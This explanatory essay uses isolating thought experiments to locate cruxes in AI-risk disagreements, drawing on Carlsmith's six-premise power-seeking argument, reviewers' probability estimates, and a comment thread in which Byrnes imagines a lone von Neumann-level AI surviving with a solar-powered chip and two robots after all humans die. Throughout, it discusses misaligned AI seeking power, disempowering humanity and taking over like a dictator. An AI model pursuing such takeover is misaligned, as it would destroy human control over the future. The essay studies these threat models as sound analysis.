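# Thought experiments that isolate one premise in disagreements about AI risk

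## What is an isolating thought experiment, and what is a crux?

An isolating thought experiment is an imagined case that fixes every premise of an argument except one. If two people still disagree about the imagined case, they must disagree about the premise it leaves open. The method suits arguments about AI risk because people tend to disagree on several things at once and state only their overall conclusions.

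Two colleagues might disagree about the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. One says 60 per cent and the other says 2 per cent. To explain the difference, the first talks about how quickly AI is improving and the second about how many people it takes to run a power grid, so neither answers the other. Some real estimates are even further apart. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put the figure below 0.01 per cent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts it above 95 per cent. Some of the difference between such figures is verbal, since people have different outcomes and time spans in mind, and some assume that very capable AI arrives while others do not. But much of it is real disagreement, and the figures alone don't show what that disagreement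 is about.

### The chain of premises

A premise is one of the claims on which a conclusion rests. The usual argument for the risk has five, and each takes the earlier ones as given:

1. People build very capable AI.
2. Some of it is misaligned: it pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not accept.
3. The misaligned AI seeks power, because power is useful for almost any goal.
4. It can win a conflict with people.
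5. It can carry on without them. AI that meets this condition is self-sufficient, which means that AI systems, with the machines they operate, could maintain and multiply themselves with no human labour.

Writers divide the argument for AI risk into different premises. The version that other authors most often analyze comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which has six premises about the period up to 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes and carries out plans, and understands how gaining power over people would affect those plans; (2) there are strong incentives to build it; (3) it is much harder to build a version that would never seek power in unintended ways than one that would but still looks attractive enough to deploy; (4) some deployed systems seek power in unintended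 ways and cause damage on the order of a trillion dollars; (5) this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) discusses nearly the same issues under the headings of timelines, misalignment, power-seeking, disempowerment and catastrophe, but adds a separate premise that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are still in training. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, use only two premises: AI systems become extremely powerful, and if they do, they destroy humanity. They then sort the ways humanity might survive into "survival stories", in each of which one of the two premises is false.

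The fifth link in the list above is not among Carlsmith's six premises. His argument doesn't need it, because AI that kept people working under its control would already have disempowered them, even if it still needed their labour. The link matters more for arguments that conclude AI would deliberately kill everyone, since an AI that plans ahead has a reason to spare people whose labour it needs.

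Carlsmith put rough probabilities on his premises and arrived at about 5 per cent. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he worked, then asked outside reviewers to comment on the draft, and most of them gave their own probabilities. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2 per cent, though they disagreed about most of the premises. Wallace gave only 10 per cent to the first premise, that anyone could build such systems by 2070, but 95 per cent to the claim that some of them would seek power with very damaging results if the earlier premises held. The engineer gave these 90 per cent and 10 per cent respectively.

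In the reverse case, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, and David Thorstad, a philosopher, nearly agreed on the first premise, at 77 and 75 per cent, but their totals were 65 per cent and 0.00002 per cent. Arguing about how soon powerful AI will come would have brought them no closer. They disagreed about whether power-avoiding AI is much harder to build (75 per cent against 0.1 per cent) and whether the trouble would ever grow to the disempowerment of humanity (95 per cent against 0.5 per cent). These figures are old and some of the reviewers may have changed their minds, but Thorstad has continued to challenge the same part of the argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the thesis that agents with very different goals would all find power worth seeking, and argues that none of its leading defences establishes it in a form strong enough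 for the argument to work.

Even a single person's total is hard to interpret. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to his abstract saying that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent, but he did not specify there which premises' probabilities had changed.

Kokotajlo and Nate Soares, another reviewer, both worried that splitting up the argument invites a multiple-stage fallacy, in which anyone who cuts a claim into enough steps and puts a cautious number on each will get a small product whatever the truth is. Soares added that survival may be the outcome that needs many things to go right, in which case the chain runs in the wrong direction. Carlsmith answered a similar objection in the forum discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*. He granted that the worry was real, but replied that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to be true together,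 and he wrote an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises and in both directions. His reply seems right for finding disagreements, since the premises can show where to look even if multiplying their probabilities is a poor way to compute the risk. They cover only one argument, though. Carlsmith says there are other reasons to worry about AI, and someone who rejects one of his premises may still estimate a high total risk because of them.

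### Stipulation, crux and double crux

The vocabulary for searching such a list comes largely from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning. In *Double Crux*, Sabien (2017) explains it with an example about school uniforms. One person thinks middle school pupils should wear uniforms because they make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. The other person disagrees and regards that reason as "optimistic bullshit".

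A premise is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the conclusion. The claim about rich and poor is a crux for the first person if she would give up on uniforms after learning that they make no difference to how pupils judge one another. If she would still want uniforms because they save time in the morning, the claim was not her crux, however often she brought it up. A double crux is a premise that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. Sabien counts finding one as a success even before it is settled, because the two people now agree on what the question depends on and can look for evidence.

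A stipulation is something that both parties agree to treat as true in an imagined case, whether or not they believe it. Suppose that uniforms are free and comfortable, that no teacher has to enforce them, and that no pupil minds being told what to wear. If the two people still disagree about whether this school should have uniforms, their remaining disagreement is about the effect on rich and poor. If the second person now accepts uniforms, her real objection was to the expense or the compulsion, and a study of how pupils judge one another would not have changed her mind. Both learn this without conceding anything about real schools.

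Under Sabien's definition, the conclusion is true if the crux is true and false if it isn't. When people reason in probabilities, being a crux becomes a matter of degree. For someone with a high estimate of AI risk, nearly every premise is a crux, because the argument fails if any premise does. For someone with a low estimate, a premise is a crux only if granting it would raise the estimate a lot, which depends on how likely they think the remaining premises are. On Wallace's figures, granting the first premise raises his estimate from 2 per cent to about 17. That premise is close to a double crux between him and Kokotajlo, since they were far apart on it and either would have moved a long way by changing his mind about it, although a sizeable gap would have remained.

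Thorstad had no single crux in this sense. If he accepted that power-avoiding AI is much harder to build, his overall estimate would rise a thousandfold but still be only about 0.02 per cent, because he doubted other links nearly as much. Sabien allows that someone may have eight supporting reasons, any five of which would be enough, and he advises saying so and carrying on in whatever way seems useful. An isolating case can still show what such a person thinks about one link, even though the whole disagreement doesn't depend on it.

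### Relatives of the method

In the double crux technique, as CFAR teaches it, two people start by choosing a disagreement, which can be a difference in confidence, such as 60 per cent against 90. They define their terms and find specific test cases, then each lists their cruxes and they compare lists. When they have a candidate, they imagine that it is true and then that it is false, to check that their minds really would change. If the candidate is still too vague to investigate, they look for a further crux beneath it. Sabien says that the search for cruxes is the weakest part of the teaching, and that CFAR has not fully worked out what makes it succeed. A later version, which Sabien wrote for CFAR's handbook, is labelled "Preliminary/tentative". An isolating thought experiment is one tool for finding cruxes, because people often misjudge which of their reasons matters to them, and a concrete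 case gives them something to react to.

John Stuart Mill described the same logic in *A System of Logic* (1843) as the method of difference. If an effect occurs in only one of two situations, and the situations differ in a single circumstance, that circumstance is the cause of the effect, or an indispensable part of the cause. Controlled experiments work this way. In an isolating thought experiment, the effect is a disagreement between two people about the real world. They imagine the world without one of its features and see whether they still disagree. An imagined comparison is free, and it allows controls that no laboratory could arrange. But the two people work out the result from what they already believe instead of observing it, so they learn about their beliefs, and about AI only to the extent that those beliefs are sound.

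A closer relative is the "least convenient possible world", which the writer Scott Alexander described in 2009 on the discussion forum LessWrong. He had asked a friend a familiar puzzle: may a doctor kill a healthy traveller whom nobody will miss, to save ten patients who are each dying for want of a different organ? The friend said no, because patients' bodies often reject organs from random donors. This was medically accurate but irrelevant to the moral question, so Alexander asked him to imagine a world in which every donor was compatible with every patient. The friend declined to answer. Alexander's rule is that a person should either reject the basis of an argument outright or accept it and name the particular fact that stops it from applying in the real world. For example, someone whose only objection to giving money to poor countries is that corrupt rulers will steal it should look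 for a poor country without corrupt rulers. For worlds that are all but impossible, LessWrong's *Least convenient possible world* advises accepting that the argument is valid there and disputing whether it applies here.

In a dispute about AI, the convenient fact might be that people can always switch the machines off. If a sceptic is asked to suppose that nobody can reach the switch and is still unworried, they already had some other reason, and the conversation can turn to that one. Alexander's device rules out a single excuse and leaves the others available, which makes it a good check on one's own excuses, while an isolating case rules out all of them but one.

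### Isolating cases, forecasts, parables and proofs of possibility

Many stories about AI and catastrophe look alike but are written for different purposes, and someone who mistakes the purpose will raise an objection that doesn't apply. A reader can identify the purpose by checking whether the author claims that the story is realistic.

A forecaster makes a claim about what will happen. Carlsmith chose the year 2070 partly because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see his claims confirmed or falsified. Readers can reasonably object that a forecast is unlikely or that it leaves out the government's response.

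Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, make a weaker claim. They tell stories in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans, and present them as possible but not inevitable. They sort the stories by who, if anyone, meant to kill: states, other institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. Their main purpose is to answer people who hear that AI could kill everyone and ask "But how?" One story without an impossible step is enough to answer that question, so a critic has to find a step that could not happen, and showing that the story is improbable does not refute it. Critch and Tsimerman also hope the stories will persuade the public to support preventive measures.

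A parable persuades by likeness, so its events don't have to be possible, and useful objections to it concern the likeness. One parable in this debate is roughly that chimpanzees, given the choice, would have been wise to think twice before building humans, and that people should think twice before building something cleverer than themselves. Carlsmith, who calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight", gives two objections. The first is that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet have never controlled what happens to mice. The second is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will control a good part of the process that produces AI.

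An isolating thought experiment doesn't have to be realistic, and neither does a parable, but a parable is meant to lead the listener to a particular verdict and an isolating thought experiment is not. When two people discussing Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on sudden leaps in AI capability, imagined every human dropping dead at once, neither was predicting it. It is therefore no objection that people would never all die at the same moment. The objections that count are that the case lets a second premise vary, or that the two parties have understood the stipulation differently. Greater realism can make a case worse. A war that killed everyone would be more realistic than a simultaneous collapse, but it would also wreck power stations and chip factories, and two people who disagreed about whether AI could carry on might only be disagreeing about the damage.

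## What happened when two people imagined every human dropping dead at once?

The case comes from the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*, which Byrnes published in June 2025. The essay argues that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at nearly everything. Byrnes expects someone to find a different design, closer to the way the brain learns, that gets there quickly and with little computing power. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run an AI as able and quick as a person, and that the new design would go from looking irrelevant to being superintelligent in at most about two years. Such an AI would appear in a world much like today's, where people still run the power stations and chip factories.

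He has two answers to the objection that such an AI would spare people because it needed their labour. The first is that an AI could take power and let the world go on building chips and robots for a few decades before it got rid of people. But he actually believes that an AI could rebuild industry by itself after very little preparation. He adds that this "isn't much of a crux for doom", presumably because the slower scenario ends the same way, though one of his readers thought a great deal depended on it.

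### The argument about logistics

The commenter wrote that the most important crux about the speed of AI progress, apart from how much cleverer AI can get without more computing power, is how far logistics would hold a superintelligence back. Logistics means getting materials, parts and energy to where they are needed. The commenter thought a good part of the fear of AI rests on a hidden assumption that a superintelligence would find this easy. For example, it might develop the nanotechnology that the engineer Eric Drexler envisioned, in which tiny machines build things atom by atom, and then make whatever it needed from local materials.

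The commenter thought such technology, if possible, would take far more time and experimentation than game-playing AI has led people to expect. A system that teaches itself Go can lose a million games at almost no cost, but failed experiments in most other fields are expensive.

Byrnes first asked whether he had understood the commenter's position. As he restated it, a misaligned superintelligence that needed hardly any computing power would still have to learn things by experiment, so it would depend on people and their infrastructure for some time. The commenter said this was basically right.

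Each also made a concession for the sake of argument. Byrnes assumed that exotic nanotechnology does not exist. The commenter assumed that technology which removes most of the logistics does exist, but takes a year or more of real-world experiments to develop. Under either assumption, the AI has no nanotechnology in its first year, so the two could drop the subject and discuss ordinary machines.

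Byrnes claimed that if infrastructure failed, an AI could rebuild it with as little as one chip connected to a solar cell and one remotely operated robot, provided the robot could build more robots and scavenge more chips and panels. The commenter disagreed and called this "the entire crux". They wrote that robots and solar-powered chips depend on modern industry and would stop working within "weeks or months" without it. They also thought that unless AI systems had already automated the economy, they would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots, because fewer resources are now within easy reach and the systems would have very little computing power.

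The commenter gave no calculation for either figure. "Weeks or months" is how long existing machines would last, while 300 to 3,000 years is how long it would take before new ones could be made steadily. Even if the existing machines lasted for decades, an AI could run out of them before it learned to replace them.

### The imagined case

Byrnes responded to the shorter figure by asking the commenter to imagine that all humans on Earth drop dead at the same moment, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on one chip with a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. The robots can scavenge more chips and panels to run more copies of the AI, and they can build more robots from spare parts. Byrnes asked, "What exactly is going to break in 'weeks or months'?"

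Each item in the story disposes of an objection that could otherwise have taken over the conversation:

| Stipulation | Objection it removes |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies at once | People would fight back, switch the AI off or refuse to work for it |
| The AI is as able as von Neumann | It would not be clever enough to work out the repairs |
| It runs on one chip | It would need a data centre and the staff to run it |
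| The chip has a solar panel | The electricity grid would fail |
| It has two remotely operated robots | Software has no hands, and a lone robot that broke down would have nothing to mend it |
| There is no exotic nanotechnology | The AI succeeds only through an invention that may be impossible |

The essay is about superintelligence, but Byrnes gave this AI only the ability of a very gifted human, so the commenter could not complain that it succeeded by magic. He also increased the number of robots from one in his previous comment to two, which let him point out that either could repair the other. Because there is no war, houses and data centres remain as an enormous store of parts. These choices narrow the disagreement to whether a clever operator with a couple of machines could keep salvaged hardware going and eventually replace it.

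Byrnes thought nothing important would break so soon. Solar cells can work for 30 years, and he had seen reports of GPUs, the graphics chips on which most AI runs, lasting for decades. An AI that could not get new GPUs would keep the ones it had free of dust and much cooler than their makers require. It could find decent GPUs in every house on the street and, he believed, hundreds of millions more in big data centres.

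Students had built crude, fingerless robots for about $20,000 that could vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control. The comparison is partly fair because the AI would replace the human operator, but cooking a meal is much easier than building another robot. He noted that competent engineers can make impressive mechanical hands for finer work from widely available parts.

Chips are harder, and Byrnes granted that it would take "a long while" before the AI and its copies could run a semiconductor supply chain. But he thought they could manage with a much simpler one than today's, which manufacturers have optimised for cost. The most advanced factories print patterns onto chips with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that are extraordinarily hard to build. A far simpler machine can draw even finer patterns with a beam of electrons, but so slowly that a manufacturer would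 need square kilometres of warehouses full of these machines. No company would pay for that, but an AI with no competitors and no deadline might build them anyway.

He added that brains are computing devices that grow from widely available raw materials, so an AI might in principle grow something similar in vats. He expected the AI to sustain itself indefinitely and said that, unless he had misunderstood the commenter, he was confused about why the commenter did not.

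The same message ended with the question of why an AI couldn't make itself dictator, as Joseph Stalin did with ordinary human intelligence. That question concerns a world full of living people, whom the imagined case had removed. The commenter now had to answer two questions in one reply, only one of which was about the imagined case.

### The reply about the grid

The commenter answered that the power generators sustaining the AI would break within weeks or months. They said the grid would collapse within days, and even if the AI could build GPUs, it would have no electricity to run them after two weeks at most. This claim rested on two Reddit comments, one from a forum about surviving zombies. These are weak sources, but nobody in the exchange disputed the claim. However, it did not apply to a chip with its own solar panel.

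The commenter gave a longer and more relevant answer about Stalin. They wrote that he waited patiently, already held the powerful post of General Secretary, and made and broke alliances when it suited him. He never had to create a civilisation from nothing. The commenter expected a successful AI takeover to look much like that. They insisted that they had never denied a takeover could happen in the long run, and had said only that it would not be trivial unless the AI could solve its logistics.

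Byrnes quoted his scenario and the commenter's reply, and pointed out that he had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need a grid. He acknowledged that home solar systems where he lives shut off whenever the grid goes down. But he believed that a resourceful electrical engineer could work around this with car batteries, wires and the electronics already attached to the panel, and that an AI as clever as von Neumann could do the same with a robot. He then asked whether the commenter had been responding to something else, explaining that he was "just trying to narrow down where we disagree".

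The commenter had missed the part of the comment that said the AI ran only on solar power, and so had been addressing a different scenario. Given that assumption, they agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly, and that such an AI is therefore an existential threat if it is misaligned.

### Whether the commenter changed their mind

By the end the two had cleared up a misreading and agreed that an AI with these means could rebuild in principle, though their agreement doesn't show that it could. In another online discussion of a lone AI with a solar cell and a robot, one participant suspected that robots built from salvaged car parts would lose reliability and finesse with every generation, while the work wore out the original robot, so the process would never get going. None of the stipulations rules this out, so the commenter under *Foom & Doom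 1* could have raised this objection without misreading anything, but didn't.

The commenter said they had been talking about a different scenario, and most of the thread supports this. They had always accepted that AI could take over in the long run. Before Byrnes posed his case, they had written that once superintelligent AI can support itself on things like personal computers, people have lost all control and can only hope that the AI is aligned. An AI that needs one chip and one panel is already close to that point, so agreeing that it would be dangerous if misaligned was only a small concession.

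The commenter's earlier claim that everything would fail in weeks or months is harder to explain, because it explicitly included solar-powered chips, and a chip with its own panel doesn't stop when the grid collapses. Perhaps they were thinking of the grid from the start and assumed the panels were connected to it, as rooftop panels usually are. Or perhaps they believed the hardware itself would fail and dropped that belief when Byrnes listed how long it lasts, which would be a real but small change of mind. Either way, the estimate of 300 to 3,000 years was unaffected, since an AI that needed a thousand years would still be rebuilding painfully and slowly.

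The case also doesn't fully support the last step of the concession. An AI that could manage after everyone had died is a threat to humanity only if it would also seek power and could win a conflict with people, and the case doesn't address either premise. If the commenter had doubted either one, the story about the solar panel shouldn't have changed their mind. They seem to have accepted both already, at least for the long run.

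The two people mostly discovered that they had been answering different questions. Byrnes wanted to know whether an AI could ever get by without people, and the commenter cared about how soon. Elsewhere in the thread, the commenter told another participant that it really matters whether doom would take one to four weeks, one to twelve months or one to ten years, because people could use the extra time. The imagined case could not bring out that disagreement, because once everyone is dead, the AI "has all the time in the world", as Byrnes put it, and being slow does it almost no harm.

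### Time, computing power and the way there

Slowness would still hurt the AI, because its salvaged hardware wears out. If solar panels last about 30 years and steady production of robots is at least 300 years away, the AI has to keep going for at least ten panel lifetimes. Hundreds of millions of spare chips would help, as would an early success at making simple panels. But neither Byrnes nor the commenter compared the two figures, and Byrnes never gave a number for his "long while". A better way to examine the commenter's disagreement would have been to keep the same AI, panel and robots and ask in what year the AI makes its first new chip, and how many of the old ones still work by then.

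That would take engineering work that a comment thread can't supply. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, recommends roughly this kind of work. It calls for exploratory engineering, which means working out a detailed and plausible path to a technology that nobody has built, combined with explicit assumptions about AI. One of its examples is how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive with a large number of AI systems that match human abilities and work at human speed, or a hundred times faster. Someone could ask the same about building a chip factory from scrap. The answer would probably depend heavily on how many copies of the AI the salvaged chips can run.

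The single chip is therefore the most contentious item in the story. In the reply about the grid, the commenter also said that the AI would be short of time partly because the first AI able to transform the world would need more computing power than Byrnes expects. The misreading does not explain that remark. If such an AI fills a data centre, one solar panel can't run it, and it would stop when the grid failed. A gaming card draws a few hundred watts, about what one panel gives in full sun. An AI that needed ten thousand cards would need about ten thousand panels, with batteries for the night, and its two robots would have to set all of this up before the existing supply failed. The solar panel therefore answers the objection about the grid only for someone who also accepts that the AI could run on one chip.

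The two had briefly discussed this before the thought experiment came up, without making progress. The commenter argued that nobody outside the AI companies has the resources to run a superintelligence, because it would need many chips with very fast connections. Byrnes replied that he expected future AI to be much more efficient, and that running a finished system is less demanding than training one.

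Another reader of the essay disputed the estimate with rough arithmetic. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells, so an AI that needed a one-byte number for each connection would need 100 trillion bytes of memory, thousands of times what a gaming card holds. The reader admitted that treating a connection in the brain as one number in an AI is very crude. Byrnes bases his own figure on his opinions about which computations the brain performs. He says in the essay that most people who work on AI safety expect today's kind of AI to lead to superintelligence, so most of them would presumably have rejected his premise about the chip.

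The commenter also thought the story begins after the hardest part, which is automating enough of the economy that people are no longer needed. Another participant in the thread held that without nanotechnology a hostile AI would first need robot mines and factories, and so would need people's cooperation until they were built. This participant thought people would cooperate readily, because an AI could promise them wealth, leisure and better medicine. The commenter agreed with much of this but maintained that the delay was valuable. Neither needed to know what would happen to a lone AI on an empty planet, because in this scenario the machines are built before the people are gone.

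Even an AI that could survive in Byrnes's story might prefer not to try. In the other discussion about salvage, a participant said that scavenging its way back to industry would be riskier for an AI than waiting until it was self-sufficient. Someone answered that waiting is risky too. The AI's choice would depend on how likely people are to stop it while it waits, and the imagined case has no people in it.

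## How does fixing one premise show where a disagreement lies?

Byrnes and the commenter argued without numbers, but a rule of elementary probability explains why a case like theirs can locate a disagreement. Let C be a catastrophe and let S be a premise, for example that AI could keep itself running without people. Then:

P(C) = P(C|S) × P(S) + P(C|not S) × P(not S)

P(S) is how likely someone thinks the premise is to be true. P(C|S), read as "the probability of C given S", is a conditional probability. It is how likely they think a catastrophe is if the premise is true, and P(C|not S) is how likely they think one is if the premise is false. The formula divides possible futures into those where S holds and those where it doesn't, and weights the risk in each group by how likely that group is.

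A person's total therefore depends on three numbers, and two people can differ on any of them. When both stipulate S, they set P(S) to 1 and P(not S) to 0, so the second half of the formula disappears and the total equals P(C|S). Any remaining difference between their totals is a difference in P(C|S).

### Two pairs of people with the same totals

In this invented example, Ann thinks S is 80 per cent likely. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 50 per cent if S is true and 5 per cent if it is false, so her total risk is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.41. Ben thinks S is only 10 per cent likely and puts the risk at 40 per cent if it is true and 2 per cent if it is false, so his total risk is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.058.

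Their totals differ by 0.352. If they both suppose that S is true, Ann's estimate is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.4, so the difference falls to 0.10. Most of their dispute is therefore about whether S is true. If S is the premise about self-sufficiency, they should discuss power stations and chip factories before the motives of AI systems.

Cara and Dan, who are also invented, have exactly the same totals as Ann and Ben:

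| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of S | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Risk if S is true | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Risk if S is false | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| Total risk | 0.41 | 0.058 | 0.41 | 0.058 |

Someone who heard only the totals could not tell the two pairs apart. But when Cara and Dan suppose that S is true, the gap between their estimates nearly doubles, from 0.352 to 0.70. It was smaller before because each gave a 50% probability to futures without S, where neither expects much risk. Research into S would not reconcile them, since they already agree on how likely it is, and evidence for S would widen the gap.

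A gap that closes when S is stipulated is slightly harder to interpret than one that remains. Two people might both give S a probability of 0.5 and both put the risk at 0.5 if S is true, but if S is false, one puts the risk at 0.4 and the other at zero. Their total risk estimates are then 0.45 and 0.25. Stipulating S removes the difference, even though they agree on how likely S is. They disagree about the risk if S is false, and they can discover this by stipulating that S is false instead.

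For many links in the argument for AI risk, this second check changes little, because the argument predicts little danger if a link fails. Carlsmith points out that a catastrophe could still happen even if one of his premises is false. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that his second premise describes. But he would add only a percentage point or two to his total risk estimate for such cases. Self-sufficiency is an exception, because an AI that still needed human labour could take control anyway.

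### Swapping one number at a time

The fall from 0.352 to 0.10 is a quick guide, but it doesn't show what share of the original gap came from S, because the first figure is the gap given what Ann and Ben actually believe and the second is the gap if S is certain. To find that share, they can exchange a single number and keep the rest of their original estimates.

Suppose Ben adopts Ann's probability for S and keeps his other two numbers. His total becomes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.324, which closes 76 per cent of the gap. If Ann instead adopts Ben's probability for S, her total becomes 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.095, which closes 89 per cent of the gap.

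Both swaps change P(S) by 0.7, but that changes Ann's risk estimate more than Ben's. She thinks S adds 0.45 to the risk (0.5 minus 0.05), while Ben thinks it adds 0.38. The gap therefore closes by 0.315 (0.7 × 0.45) when Ann's P(S) is swapped and by 0.266 (0.7 × 0.38) when Ben's is.

The same thing happens if Ben adopts all of Ann's numbers one at a time. Adopting her P(S) changes his overall estimate by 0.266 if he does it first, and by 0.315 if he does it after adopting her two risk estimates. The difference of 0.049 exists only because they disagree about both P(S) and the risk estimates, and the order of the steps determines which disagreement it is attributed to.

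The standard way to handle this in game theory is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's joint winnings when each member's contribution depends on who has already joined. It averages each member's contribution over every order in which the group could have formed. Ann's three numbers can replace Ben's in six orders. Averaged over all six, the disagreement about P(S) accounts for 82.5 per cent of the gap, the disagreement about the risk if S is true for 12.8 per cent, and the disagreement about the risk if S is false for 4.7 per cent.

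These shares always add up to the whole gap, but the results of single swaps may not. In an actual argument, the two swaps are often more useful than their average, which describes neither person's change of mind. Each swap is a numerical version of the test for a crux. Ben learns from one how far he would move if he came to share Ann's view of S, and Ann learns from the other how far she would move if she came to share his.

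### Six premises and two reviewers

The probability that every premise in a chain is true equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent is the product of six such probabilities.

Two of Carlsmith's reviewers gave very different estimates. Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave his numbers, which he called off the cuff, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, gave his in his answers to Open Philanthropy's questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*. The figures below are historical and predate ChatGPT.

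| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Soares | Garfinkel | Soares divided by Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful, planning AI is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 30% | 2.8 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 3. Versions that avoid seeking power are much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 15% | 6 |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do about $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 50% | 1.9 |
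| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power | 40% | 95% | 30% | 3.2 |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 75% | 1.3 |
| All six | 5% | 69% | 0.4% | 170 |

Soares's total is about 170 times Garfinkel's. Each total is a product, so the six ratios in the last column multiply to about 170. The largest ratio is 6, for the third premise, so the two men disagreed most about how hard it is to build AI that avoids seeking power. Garfinkel also named this premise as his most important disagreement with Carlsmith.

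When the gap is measured in percentage points, the share due to each premise depends heavily on the order in which the premises are changed. If Garfinkel had adopted Soares's 90 per cent for the third premise, his total would have risen from 0.4 to 2.4 per cent, closing 3 per cent of the gap. If Soares had adopted Garfinkel's 15 per cent, his total would have fallen from 69 to 11.5 per cent, closing 84 per cent of it. Like Thorstad, Garfinkel doubted too many premises for changing one to raise his total much. In the Shapley average over all 720 orders, the third premise accounts for 29 per cent of the gap, still the largest share, followed by the fifth with 22 per cent and the first with 21.

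The third premise shows the largest disagreement by either measure, but that result depends on how Carlsmith divided the argument. Garfinkel found it hard to judge the fourth and fifth premises separately, because a trillion dollars of damage could mean anything from a financial crash to a pandemic. He would have preferred to skip the fourth and estimate the chance of permanent disempowerment directly. Combining the two premises gives 90 per cent for Soares and 15 for Garfinkel, the same as their figures for the third premise. They then disagree most, and equally, about how hard it is to build safe AI and whether people could recover from failing to do so.

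Soares and Carlsmith also defined AI worth worrying about slightly differently. Soares said this might have moved some of his disagreement from one premise to another. Readers can therefore use the table to choose which premises to ask about first, and the two men's reasons to decide what to ask.

Garfinkel's and Soares's reasons have little in common on the third premise. Garfinkel doubted that ordinary training would produce AI that tries to conquer the world if its trainers consistently penalised any kind of violence or coercion. He argued that some failures come naturally to a technology and others don't. Planes crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it, but no sensible way of making trousers results in trousers that explode, and he thought it an open question which of the two a dangerous AI resembles. Soares compared hoping that AI will be easy to align to hoping that one's code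 will have no bugs. He thought the problem didn't have to be extraordinarily hard, only too hard to solve in the short time between the first sufficiently capable AI and someone deploying one.

An imagined case could separate these reasons. Suppose that developers have thirty years to study the first very capable systems before anyone may deploy one. If Soares's estimate dropped to near Garfinkel's, they had mostly been disagreeing about the time available, and if it stayed high, they disagreed about what training does to an AI's goals. Carlsmith asked Soares a similar question in the margin of the review: how would his numbers change if powerful AI arrived only after 2070? Soares answered that he would give humanity much better odds. His later estimates thus depended on when AI arrives, so stipulating only that it does arrive leaves the timing unspecified, which mattered a lot to him.

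### The objection to multiplying many stages

Soares and Kokotajlo both worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. The usual example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, which works out to 1 in 64, or less than 2 per cent, for all six. After Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 75 per cent.

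Yudkowsky made this the standard example of the fallacy. In a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman 2016), Yudkowsky says that Silver's first mistake was probably to judge the later stages by what he believed at the outset. Someone estimating the fifth stage should imagine that Trump has already won the first four and ask what they would think of him then, because a candidate who has got that far is probably stronger than he first looked.

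People who have learned to distrust confident predictions may be especially prone to setting the probability of each stage too low. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, notes that the markets' 75 per cent meant roughly an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 per cent chance of getting through the convention. Someone who knows how often confident forecasters are wrong may find those figures rash and put down lower ones. The election is weak evidence that the method usually errs, since events given a 2 per cent chance should sometimes happen.

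According to Soares, when an argument has n steps and the estimate for each is reasonably uncertain, the final probability drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith had offered both a six-step and a three-step version of his argument, and his estimate of 5 per cent falls between the two figures. Soares feared that this estimate reflected the number of steps more than anything about AI.

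He tried the test on himself. His estimates on the three-step version were 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. His estimates on the six-step version multiplied to 69 per cent, and he took the difference as a sign that he had not fully escaped the bias. The longer list lowered even a wary reader's total by 8 points, which is noticeable but small compared with the gap between 69 per cent and Garfinkel's 0.4 per cent. Garfinkel's total is also well below the 1.5 per cent that six estimates of 50 per cent would produce, so he must have thought some of the premises improbable, not just chosen cautious numbers near the middle of the scale.

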